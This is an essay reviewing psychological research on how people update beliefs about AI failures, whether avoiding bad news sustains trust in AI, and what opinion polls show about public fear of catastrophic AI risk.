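If people gave good news about an AI's error rate more weight than bad news, two users who saw the same error rate of 30% would end up with different beliefs. One who had expected 10% would raise their estimate to about 17%, while one who had expected 50% would lower theirs to about 36%. Despite seeing the evidence, the first user would still think the system was much better than it was.

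Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this pattern is a statistical artefact. They found no optimistic bias in five experiments of their own. One of their objections is that people can have good reasons to think an average doesn't apply to them.

Suppose a developer writes unusually careful instructions and thinks their AI agent fails on 10% of tasks, compared with 20% for the average user. The odds of failure are then 1 to 9 for the developer and 1 to 4 for the average user, so the developer's odds are 0.44 times the average. The developer then learns that the average failure rate is really 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds by 0.44 gives odds of about 0.19, or a failure rate of 16%. Moving from 10% to 16% is therefore the correct update, though it looks like resistance to bad news because it covers only 6 of the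 20 points between 10% and 30%.

Now suppose the same developer had started more pessimistic, expecting 40% for their own agent and 60% for the average. Their odds are again 0.44 times the average odds, so on learning that the average is 30%, they should again end up at 16%. This time they move 24 points, although their first estimate was only 10 points above the figure they saw. An unbiased person can therefore appear to react strongly to good news and weakly to bad news.

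If the objection is right and the pattern comes from the arithmetic of rare events, people should look too pessimistic about rare good events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* calls this prediction crucial, and Shah and colleagues report finding such pessimism.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that the artefact arises only if most people think they are at lower risk than average. In the simulation by Shah and colleagues, people's own odds averaged 0.70 times the odds they gave for others. In Garrett and Sharot's data from real participants, the average was 1.12, not significantly different from 1. They also attribute the pessimism about good events to the use of mostly low-probability events, which leaves more room to change estimates in one direction than the other. When they used a balanced set, people favoured good news about both good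 and bad events.

The two sides also disagree about neutral events, which nobody has a reason to be optimistic about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, report the same lopsided pattern for these events, which would mean that wishful thinking isn't needed to produce it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent and found no such pattern in their main analysis. But of three further measures, two showed a bias in the opposite direction and one showed the bias Burton and colleagues had reported. Whether the pattern appears seems to depend partly on the method of analysis.

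Comparing people with an ideal reasoner helps to separate optimism from a general reluctance to change beliefs. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, calculated how much each of 27 participants should have changed their beliefs. On average, participants fell short by 3.5 percentage points after good news and 5.5 after bad news. They resisted bad news more, but most of that shortfall also occurred after good news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* likewise found widespread conservatism, meaning that people change their beliefs less than the evidence warrants.

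Any remaining optimism is probably weak. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, a study of 604 people, found a difference of only 0.16 standard deviations between reactions to good and bad news. Of the participants, 47.2% gave more weight to good news and 32.7% to bad news.

None of these studies is about AI. They suggest that a user who learns that a system fails more often than expected will probably revise their opinion too little, mostly because people are slow to revise any opinion. A user who wants the system to be good may be somewhat slower. People would also be too slow to raise a low opinion of an AI after it improved.

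### When people want the AI to fail

Some people welcome an AI's failures. A translator whose income depends on machines making mistakes would be relieved to read about bad machine translations and worried to read about good ones. The motives that lead a satisfied user to avoid failure reports should lead this translator to seek them out, treat each mistake as typical and dismiss signs of improvement as marketing. Nonsmokers in Brock and Balloun's experiment likewise worked harder to hear that smoking causes cancer.

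There is little direct evidence that threatened workers look for failures in AI, and some findings complicate the idea. When Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants an ambiguous mistake that they could easily have blamed on the AI, the participants took more of the blame themselves. Dong and Bocian cite research by Granulo and colleagues in which people preferred that other workers be replaced by humans, but found it more acceptable to be replaced by a robot themselves. Losing a job to a machine seems to hurt self-worth less than losing it to another person. A threat to income may therefore give workers a stronger reason to look for failures than a threat to pride.

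People can also keep a low opinion of AI despite evidence in its favor. Hüholt cites work by Bigman and Gray in which people objected to machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well. This could reflect bias or principle. If someone thinks only a person should decide whether to end a patient's treatment, a good choice by a machine gives them no reason to change their mind.

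People who want an AI to fail may find real faults that its admirers overlook. But they are mistaken when they treat those faults as a measure of how often the system fails. If a translator searches 1,000 machine-translated sentences for glaring mistakes and posts the 12 worst, all 12 may be genuine, but readers who see only those can't tell whether the system gets 2% of sentences wrong or 50%.

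## Does avoiding bad news keep trust in AI high?

A manager who wants an AI system to succeed has a reason to skip reports of its failures. Skipping them leaves the manager's trust intact, and that trust makes the next report seem less worth reading. If many users behave this way, trust in a system could stay high however badly it performs. Psychologists who studied how people think about their governments have given the most detailed account of such a loop.

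### From confusion to trust and back to ignorance

In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay (2012) propose that many people who don't understand an important issue, such as energy or the economy, avoid learning about it. Not understanding the issue makes them feel helpless, so they feel they depend on the government to handle it. Doubting someone you depend on is uncomfortable, so their trust in the government grows. To protect that trust, they avoid news that might show the government failing, and they stay uninformed.

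Five studies tested parts of this loop. In the first, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental energy sources, described either in plain words or technical jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted the government agencies that would manage the technology more (6.31 versus 5.39 on a nine-point scale). This is odd, because a technology that is harder to understand is presumably also harder to manage.

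In the second study, 46 students read about a biofuel. They also rated how well pictures of one figure depending on another represented the public and the government. The complex description made students feel more dependent on the government (5.13 compared with 4.28) and trust it more (5.37 compared with 4.53). It also made them more willing to let politicians have the final say over energy. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, suggested that feeling dependent explained part of the rise in trust.

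In the third study, 163 Americans rated how complex they found the management of energy resources, then read that the country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. To measure avoidance, the study also had them rate statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". Among people who had read that the oil would run out in 40 years, those who found the subject more complex had a stronger wish to avoid learning about it, but complexity made no significant difference among those who had read 240 years.

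In the fourth study, 197 Americans read a simple or a complex account of the economy in early 2011, while the country was recovering from a recession. They then rated headlines, believing that their ratings would influence which article they might have to read. Among people who said the recession affected them directly, those who read the complex account were less interested in negative headlines, and in vague ones that could have meant good or bad news, than those who read the simple account. The two groups were about equally interested in positive headlines.

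After the simple account, the more the recession affected people, the more of the negative articles they wanted to read. The complex account mainly removed this added interest. Among people whom the recession had hardly affected, it even increased interest in the negative articles.

The fifth study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians, again with a simple or a complex account of the economy. To measure helplessness, the researchers asked people to tick which of 18 steps, such as growing their own food, they could take to get through the recession.

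| | Simple account | Complex account |
|---|---|---|
| Steps people felt they could take (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 |
| Felt dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| Trust in the government (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 |
| Wish to avoid the subject (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 |

All four differences are in the direction the loop predicts. But even after the complex account, the average wish to avoid the subject was below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant still leaned toward wanting to know.

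### How far to believe it

Three of the five studies had fewer than 60 participants. With 24 people per group, an experiment has about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect in psychology. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because a difference must be large to be significant in a small sample.

The p-values are another reason for caution. The four main comparisons in the first two studies have p-values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. If the studies had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, any one comparison would fall in that range less than 10% of the time. Three of the four come from the same 46 students, so they are not independent, but a cluster just inside the usual threshold often means that luck or flexible analysis helped produce the results. In the third study, the claim that urgency matters is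 based on a test statistic of 1.95, which gives a p-value of about 0.053. The fifth study's results are firmer, with all four p-values at 0.02 or below.

The evidence is also weaker for some steps than for others, because the researchers varied how complex a text was but never varied trust. In the fifth study, people who trusted the government more also wanted to avoid the subject more, but only if they had read the complex account. Confusion could have caused both the trust and the avoidance. Other orderings of the steps fitted the data less well, but a sample of 58 is too small to show which ordering is right.

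People's interest in the headlines is the best evidence that they were protecting something. If the complex account had only made economics seem like hard work, it should have reduced interest in positive articles too, but it didn't. The vague headlines support this explanation less well. Before the study, 62 other people rated how likely each article was to challenge the government's ability to manage the economy. On a nine-point scale, vague headlines scored 3.46, much closer to the positive ones (3.03) than to the negative ones (4.80). Among the people most affected by the recession, the complex account reduced interest in vague and negative headlines by almost the same amount. If they were protecting their trust in the government, interest in the negative ones should have dropped more.

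None of the studies observed a loop either. Shepherd and Kay acknowledge that they did not follow people over time, so the last step, from avoidance back to ignorance, is an assumption. It is plausible, since people who don't read about a subject rarely learn much about it.

No independent team appears to have repeated the five studies. In *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters*, Shepherd and Kay (2014) applied the same idea to the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill, but researchers who didn't propose the idea still need to test it.

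The loop draws on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they lack control over their lives look for it in an outside power, such as a government or a god. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a founding study of that theory, and it failed. That attempt, *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, had 829 Dutch and American participants. Threatening some participants' sense of control did not strengthen their belief in a controlling God. Among the Americans, but not the Dutch, people who generally felt less in control believed in such a God more.

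The failure concerns religion, so it is only indirect evidence against a claim about governments. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* records a failure closer to politics. Earlier researchers had claimed that disadvantaged people see the social system as more legitimate than others do, but a large cross-country test found that the effect was mostly close to zero or reversed.

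### What would have to hold for AI

Someone confused about the economy depends on the government, but someone confused by an AI system could feel dependent on the company that built it, the regulator that oversees it, an employer or the system itself. The loop works only if people depend on the party that the bad news would discredit. For example, a patient who relies on a hospital to check its AI system might read about the system's errors calmly, because the errors don't show that the hospital has failed.

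People also have to feel stuck with the system. In earlier research that Shepherd and Kay cite, people who had just thought about how hard it would be to leave a system became more forgiving of its faults. Most chatbot users can switch to a competitor in minutes, so they have little need to persuade themselves that theirs is good. An employee whose company has rebuilt its work around a single AI system is more like a citizen who can't easily leave their country.

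Finally, the loop works only if people who avoid reports don't learn about the problems in other ways. Someone who uses an AI system every day will come across some of its mistakes without reading about them, whereas a citizen who stops reading about the economy may miss most of the evidence on how well the government manages it. The loop should therefore be weakest for obvious errors, such as a program that won't run, and strongest for problems that users can't see in their own work, such as bias against job applicants.

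*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports the one experiment that has tested whether dependence on AI increases trust, and it found the opposite. Learning about dependence on AI reduced people's trust in institutions. It also made 81.6% of them feel a lack of control, compared with 45.4% of people in a condition with humans instead of AI. Dependence can't explain the whole gap, because people felt less in control even when the AI worked as well as possible.

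The results of the two experiments on dependence may be compatible. The students who read jargon about biofuel came to feel dependent without anyone mentioning dependence, whereas the AI experiment presented it as a problem. People may protect their trust when they only vaguely feel dependent, but lose it when someone explains the danger.

There is more evidence for the first step, from ignorance to a favourable attitude. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 234 students a 25-question test about AI, then asked how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students with ten more correct answers scored about half a point lower on that scale. People in countries with less AI expertise were also more receptive to AI, and among 401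 online workers, those who knew less about AI reported having used it more.

In four polls by Tully and colleagues, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the reverse, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

But the loop does not seem to explain the pattern. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at it. They also thought it less capable and feared it more, which does not fit a comforting belief that someone competent has everything under control. For tasks that did not seem to need human qualities such as a sense of humour, the people who preferred AI were those who knew more about it. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, which can differ from trust, and did not test whether anyone avoided information.

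No study appears to have tested whether trusting an AI system makes people refuse to learn about its failures. An experimenter could describe a system to some employees in plain words and to others in the style of a technical safety document, then offer both groups the same one-line failure rate. If technical language raises trust and trust makes people avoid bad news, employees who read the technical description should trust the developer more and ask for the failure rate less often. The experimenter could also give a third group the technical description and then offer them a one-line success story. If employees turn down the success story as often as the failure rate, they are probably just tired of reading.

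### When people can't avoid the warnings

If avoiding bad news keeps trust high, then people who have to read it should trust AI less. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered experiment on health information. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the usual small-print line that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card described a risk of language models, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

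Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.73 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. A randomly chosen person who had read the cards would have lower trust than a randomly chosen person who had not about 62% of the time. Trust fell further when the cards focused on risks to health instead of risks in general. Adding an explanation of why language models go wrong had no clear effect (p = 0.071).

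The usual disclaimer had evidently given many people only a vague idea of the problem. One participant had known that the information was not always accurate, but had not known "how convincingly it could be presented as facts".

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More confidence isn't always better, however. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models were the most trusting and the most certain about when to use them. The cards brought the answers of this least knowledgeable group closer to those of people who knew more. This comparison is rough because it was exploratory and the researchers measured knowledge with only two questions.

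The experiment also didn't test whether people relied on AI at the right times. The cards contained no failure rates, and nobody had to decide whether a particular answer was correct. The drop in trust may have made some people's trust in AI better calibrated and other people's worse. Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, though few said what they would check or how.

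The effect also depended on the task. People who had read the cards leaned more toward ordinary web search for medical questions and for help managing a condition, but they still preferred AI for emotional companionship. A warning about false information may seem irrelevant to someone who mainly wants company.

Some participants read the cards and explained them away. One wrote that the AI in the examples was worse than any they had used, and another thought their $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription might explain the difference. These doubts may be partly justified, since models differ in quality. But they show that making people read a warning doesn't guarantee they will apply it to themselves.

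The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much avoidance could raise trust. Suppose reading the cards would lower anyone's trust by 0.4 points. If 15% of people declined to read them, like the onlookers in Hüholt's car experiments, average trust would be 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 points higher than if everyone had read them. If 54% declined, like Chan's loan officers on the repayment bonus, it would be about 0.22 points higher. But the bonus accounted for only about 9 of those 54 percentage points, so its effect on average trust would be less than 0.04 points.

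These numbers come from different experiments on different kinds of information, so they are only an illustration. Going by them, one chance to avoid a warning would barely change average trust, although each person who avoided it might trust AI noticeably more than if they had seen it. The effect could be larger if the information were more alarming or if people skipped reports for years. It would be smaller if the people who avoid the warning would have explained it away. On these figures, people who skip warnings for ordinary reasons, such as haste, do more to keep trust high than people who are protecting an interest.

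### When people see the errors themselves

Users also learn about failures by watching a system fail. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people how an AI system classified 14 images. Participants imagined they were either military operators looking for security threats or social media moderators protecting children. For about three-quarters of them, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image. This error was either serious or minor, and came at the beginning, the end or a random point.

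Two groups watched an AI system get 13 of 14 images right, with the one error coming last. Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when that error was serious and 3.35 when it was minor. It can be reasonable to trust a system less after a serious error, because the damage matters as well as the frequency of errors. Giving an error more weight because it came last is harder to justify, unless the system seems to be getting worse.

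In the military setting, a serious error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with a system that made no errors. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people are more forgiving when less is at stake. This may be true, but each version of the experiment had only about 23 people, so it could easily have missed a real drop. The setting also had no significant effect in their overall analysis.

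Many participants excused the errors by pointing to the system's overall accuracy or playing down the consequences, especially in the social media setting. One participant who saw an error on the first image said the system went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". This change of mind was sensible after 13 correct answers in a row, but 14 images are too few to show how often a system makes serious mistakes.

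If recent errors affect trust most, a user's trust may recover from a serious failure after a few good weeks. A record of past failures would then be most useful for reminding people of rare, serious errors that have faded from memory. Avoiding the record would do more to protect trust when people no longer have such an error in mind than when the last error was yesterday.

Research on algorithms from before chatbots suggested that trust would be much more fragile. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Tully and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a general preference for human decision-makers over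 algorithms.

Avoiding evidence of an algorithm's errors would do a great deal to preserve trust if one look at them could always destroy it, but later research found limits to this reaction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey themselves found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Most of those participants had not seen the algorithm fail, so this result is compatible with people losing trust after they see errors.

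People can also keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail badly, so ignorance of errors is not the only thing that keeps reliance high. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles kept accepting many of the chatbot's wrong answers despite immediate feedback.

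### Accepting AI while seeing its risks

In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) found that people who saw more risks in AI, such as job losses and violations of privacy, were slightly more willing to accept applications ranging from household robots to self-driving cars. Their data came from a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, interviewed at home between October 2024 and February 2025. If people accepted AI because they avoided bad news about it, we would expect those who saw more risks to be less willing to accept it.

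Ding and colleagues call this combination of openness and caution vigilant trust. A person with vigilant trust might use an AI system every day and also read about its failures, because using it gives them a reason to know its limits. That would be the opposite of the loop, but the researchers inferred vigilant trust from the pattern of answers and did not measure it directly.

Perceived risk and acceptance were only very weakly correlated, at 0.11, so differences in perceived risk account for about 1% of the differences in acceptance. The correlation between perceived benefits and acceptance was 0.49. The survey is better evidence that awareness of risk does little to put people off AI than that it makes them more accepting. Only 11.6% of respondents had heard of generative AI such as ChatGPT, so many answers must have rested on general impressions.

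People who believed that automated systems mean well did see fewer risks in AI (a correlation of −0.22), which fits the loop. But believing that the systems are competent or principled had almost no relationship with perceived risk. People who trusted the systems' intentions may have avoided bad news, or whatever led them to that trust may also have led them to see less to worry about.

The survey's main analysis may also have missed many of the people the loop describes. It left out everyone who answered "do not know" to key questions, which cut the sample by 36%, to 6,617. People who avoid news about AI are probably more likely than others to give that answer.

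Evidence from health care suggests the opposite. Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, reviewed 41 papers from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that people who perceived more risk were less accepting of AI. People may worry more about a wrong diagnosis than about a clumsy household robot. The papers defined trust in many different ways, so they are hard to compare with the Chinese survey or with each other.

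### Why surveys can't show what causes what

Suppose a survey found that employees who skip reports about their AI system's failures trust it more than those who read them. Skipping the reports may have kept their trust high. But employees who already trusted the system may have seen no point in reading about its failures. Or a long run of good results may have both increased their trust and made them lose interest in the reports. Because all three explanations would produce the same answers, the survey could not show which is correct. Opinion polls that ask each person only once have the same problem.

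AI literacy could be a shared cause of this kind in the Chinese survey. It had a correlation of 0.16 with perceived risk and 0.456 with acceptance, so people who know more about AI may both notice more risks and accept it more readily. The correlation that remains between risk and acceptance after removing the part each shares with literacy is

(0.11 − 0.16 × 0.456) / √[(1 − 0.16²) × (1 − 0.456²)] ≈ 0.04.

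More than half of an already weak correlation disappears. In the fuller model, which also included trust and perceived benefits, the link between risk and acceptance was still positive but small.

The adjustment for literacy depends on how well literacy was measured. Ding and colleagues had people describe their own literacy, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what people knew. This may be why greater literacy went with more acceptance in China but with less enthusiasm in the American studies. People who like AI may also think they understand it better than they do, in which case acceptance would raise their literacy scores rather than result from greater literacy.

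Following the same people over time would help show whether avoidance keeps trust high. PytlikZillig (2017) describes an experiment in which 185 students read about an institution they had known little about, every three months for 15 months, to see how the basis of their trust changed. A company could similarly ask its employees each month how much they trust an AI system and record who opens the next failure report. If trust usually rose before people stopped opening the reports, avoidance could not have caused that rise. But an event between two surveys, such as an embarrassing mistake in front of a client, could still change both trust and whether people open the reports.

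The company could also give the report to a random half of its employees and let the other half choose whether to see it. Suppose a quarter of those with a choice decline, and average trust is 0.1 points higher in the group with a choice than in the group given the report. If having a choice affects only the people who decline, they trust the system on average 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 points more than they would have if they had seen the report.

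The assumption may be wrong. If employees take a failure report more seriously after asking for it, as Meese's participants seem to have done with their COVID-19 results, those who choose to read it will lose more trust than those required to read it. That would lower average trust in the group with a choice, and the calculation would underestimate how much trust the others kept by not reading it.

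## Do people avoid information about large-scale dangers from AI?

An employee who reads a failure report can start checking the system's work. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control, put millions of people out of work or cause a catastrophe can do much less about it. The information is therefore less useful to them, and less distress is enough to make them avoid it.

Suppose reading a report on catastrophic risk would lead someone to write to a politician, and the letter would lower the chance of disaster by one in a billion. If preventing the disaster is worth a million units to the reader, the report has a practical value of 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 units. A loss of 0.002 units of peace of mind would then justify not reading it. In the earlier example of the filed report, the loss had to be more than 4 units.

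If the report also takes 1 unit of effort to read, its practical value falls to −0.999, and the person has a good reason to skip it even if it wouldn't distress them. Powerlessness therefore makes avoidance more likely but harder to detect, because it also makes ordinary inattention reasonable.

Concern for others can reverse the result, because a disaster would also harm about 8 billion other people. If the reader cares a thousandth as much about each of them as about themselves, the letter is worth another 8,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000 units. But if the reader thinks the letter would have no effect, its value is zero however much they care.

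People can prepare for unemployment in a way they can't for extinction. A worker who learns that AI may replace their occupation can save money or retrain, even though they can't stop the change. If both subjects were equally distressing, we should therefore expect people to avoid information about extinction more. People may also avoid information about a danger more when it seems close, as Shepherd and Kay's study of oil shortages tentatively suggests.

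### How many people say they see a danger

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Fifty-three percent said the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" was very or somewhat likely to come true, and 63% said the same of the prediction that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.

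However, 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) must have called both this and the loss of control likely. Both predictions can come true, but losing control of AI seems less likely if it never surpasses human intelligence. Between 53% and 64% of people called each of the five predictions likely, including one that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate change. Some people may call almost any prediction about AI likely when it has no deadline.

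Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds of more than 2,000 American adults in a September 2026 Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A SmarterArticles blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), puts the total at 63%: 17% "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. The poll took place days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

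The rise from 53% to 63% doesn't show that fear grew, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might call that a moderate risk but not a likely outcome. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between the two polls, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

For a 2026 study, Gallup worked with Microsoft to ask people in 37 countries how they felt about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern overall, but that worry is high in Western countries. Gault (2026) says in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

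Heavy use does not always go with fear, though. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that Singapore had the highest share of daily users, at 46%, and that 77% of people there who had heard of AI expected it to help the country. Within countries, Gallup found that frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried less. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 74% of all Americans. The survey recorded worry as an emotion, so it does not distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of extinction.

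### Why worried people keep using AI

SmarterArticles argues that Americans agree machines may destroy them, then set the thought aside and keep using the machines. It compares the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov survey with the 85% of chatbot users who found chatbots helpful. But only 58% of adults in that survey had ever used a chatbot, and only 11% of those used one every day, or about 6% of all adults. The published totals don't show how many of these people were among the 53%. Gallup's figure for worried daily users is better evidence that concern and heavy use go together.

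People may accept the danger but avoid thinking about what it implies, which would be a form of cognitive avoidance. Jain's poll seems to support this explanation. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2% thought extinction likely and did name it. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether voters prioritized AI, since about 7% of those who expected it did so (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of the others (4 out of 73).

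Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Many respondents may also have never considered the question before and given an answer they did not hold firmly, in which case they had no settled belief about extinction to avoid. Not everyone ignores the subject. GZERO Media (2026) describes an international poll in which many respondents named scenarios where AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

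In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of people thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but only 32% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on their own life. At least 21% therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect it to be mostly bad for them. They may not have let the belief affect their own plans. But the question about humanity had no deadline, so they may instead have expected the disaster to come after their death.

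People often expect AI to be worse for society than for individuals. In a survey of 2,519 American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% said the same of the risk to the average American. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear.

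Workers who expect AI to cause mass unemployment but expect to keep their own jobs may be engaging in wishful thinking, but not necessarily. If AI eliminates 20% of jobs, a worker at average risk still has an 80% chance of keeping theirs. Workers are also becoming less confident that their own jobs are safe. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% now worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

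Many worried users may simply think their own use makes no difference. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription loses a useful tool, and the danger stays the same. A law would affect everyone, so it makes sense to support one while continuing to use the chatbot, just as a driver can support a fuel tax and still drive to work.

Americans' answers about regulation fit this explanation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These people have thought about the danger at least enough to favour a remedy, although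 telling a pollster so requires no sacrifice.

Low turnout at AI safety protests doesn't show that people who report a fear of extinction are insincere. SmarterArticles points out that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, a tiny number if half the public expects a catastrophe. But few people would march even if everyone who reported that fear meant it, because one more marcher changes little and people who stay at home benefit just as much if the protest succeeds.

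Mixed feelings could also explain part of the pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that almost equal numbers of people said AI made them excited and said it made them nervous, and that many felt both. Someone who feels both may be weighing AI's benefits against its dangers.

### Supporting AI without trusting it

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) describe a similar gap between attitudes in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*. They call people's willingness to support or use AI that they do not trust the "trust paradox". In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, they showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI systems for driving, surgery, armed drones, police surveillance and social media moderation, and asked them to rate how much they supported using each system and how much they trusted it.

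People were slightly more willing to see AI used than to say they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, support exceeded trust by between 0.045 (for social media moderation) and 0.059 (for police surveillance), or about 0.2 points on the original five-point scale. Most people did not strongly support something they deeply distrusted.

Avoidance of failure rates can't explain the gap between support and trust, because every description stated how often the system was right. People also used this information. When the stated accuracy rose from 85% to 99%, support increased by 0.39 points out of 5 and trust by 0.37, but the gap remained at every level of accuracy.

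In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind these attitudes. Four seemed to matter: fear of missing out, a judgement that benefits outweigh risks, a view of AI as an efficient substitute for people, and confidence that future safeguards will solve today's problems. The last is close to optimism maintenance. But the four beliefs influenced trust and support nearly equally, so they do not explain why the levels of trust and support differed. The results also concern support for imagined systems, which is different from using a chatbot every day.

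### Does worry make people look or turn away?

Theories differ on whether worry makes people seek or avoid information about a risk. The risk information seeking and processing model, which Griffin, Dunwoody and Neuwirth proposed in 1999, predicts that worried people usually seek information because they feel that they know less than they need to. They are especially likely to search if others expect them to be informed and they think they can find something useful. The ostrich effect predicts that worry makes some people avoid information instead.

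Researchers have mostly applied the information seeking model to health and environmental risks. No study appears to have used the model to explain who seeks or avoids information about catastrophic dangers from AI, or to have measured how often people skip news about those dangers.

Research on health warnings may help predict how people respond to alarming messages about AI. In a theory published in 1992, Witte proposed that frightened people try to reduce a danger if they think they can, but if they feel helpless, they manage their fear instead, for example through denial. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found that frightening messages generally did influence people, and worked better when they included something people could do. It found no conditions in which such messages backfired. Helplessness may matter more for AI than it did in those studies, because someone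 who reads a warning about superintelligent AI has no remedy as effective as quitting is for a smoker.

Opinion polls are weak evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, despite a month of alarming statements from people inside AI companies. The warnings may have had little effect because people avoided them, because people had already made up their minds, or because the question was about daily life rather than catastrophe.

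Survey trends also count against the idea that the public is avoiding bad news about AI. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Seventy percent considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, six points more than in 2024. Attitudes cooled most among young adults (Gallup, 2026). People may overrate their own knowledge, but widespread avoidance should have made it harder for negative opinions to spread.

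The claim that the public is in denial about catastrophic AI risk is therefore supported only by argument. The polls measured what people believe, how they feel and how often they use AI, but none tested how many people would turn down information about the danger if offered it.

### Accusations of motivated belief

Each side in the debate over AI danger accuses the other of believing what suits it. People who dismiss the danger may be protecting their income, their investments or their hopes for what AI could achieve. People who stress it may gain attention, funding for their research, or rules that hold back competitors. A company can also make its product sound impressive by calling it dangerous. In Politico's poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt.

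If income led people to dismiss the danger, those who had worked in the technology industry should be less concerned than others. A YouGov survey gives only mixed support for this. Among people who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all Americans. Both shares were higher among those who had worked in the industry because fewer of them were undecided. This is a crude test, since many former technology workers have no financial stake in AI, and they may know more about it than other people.

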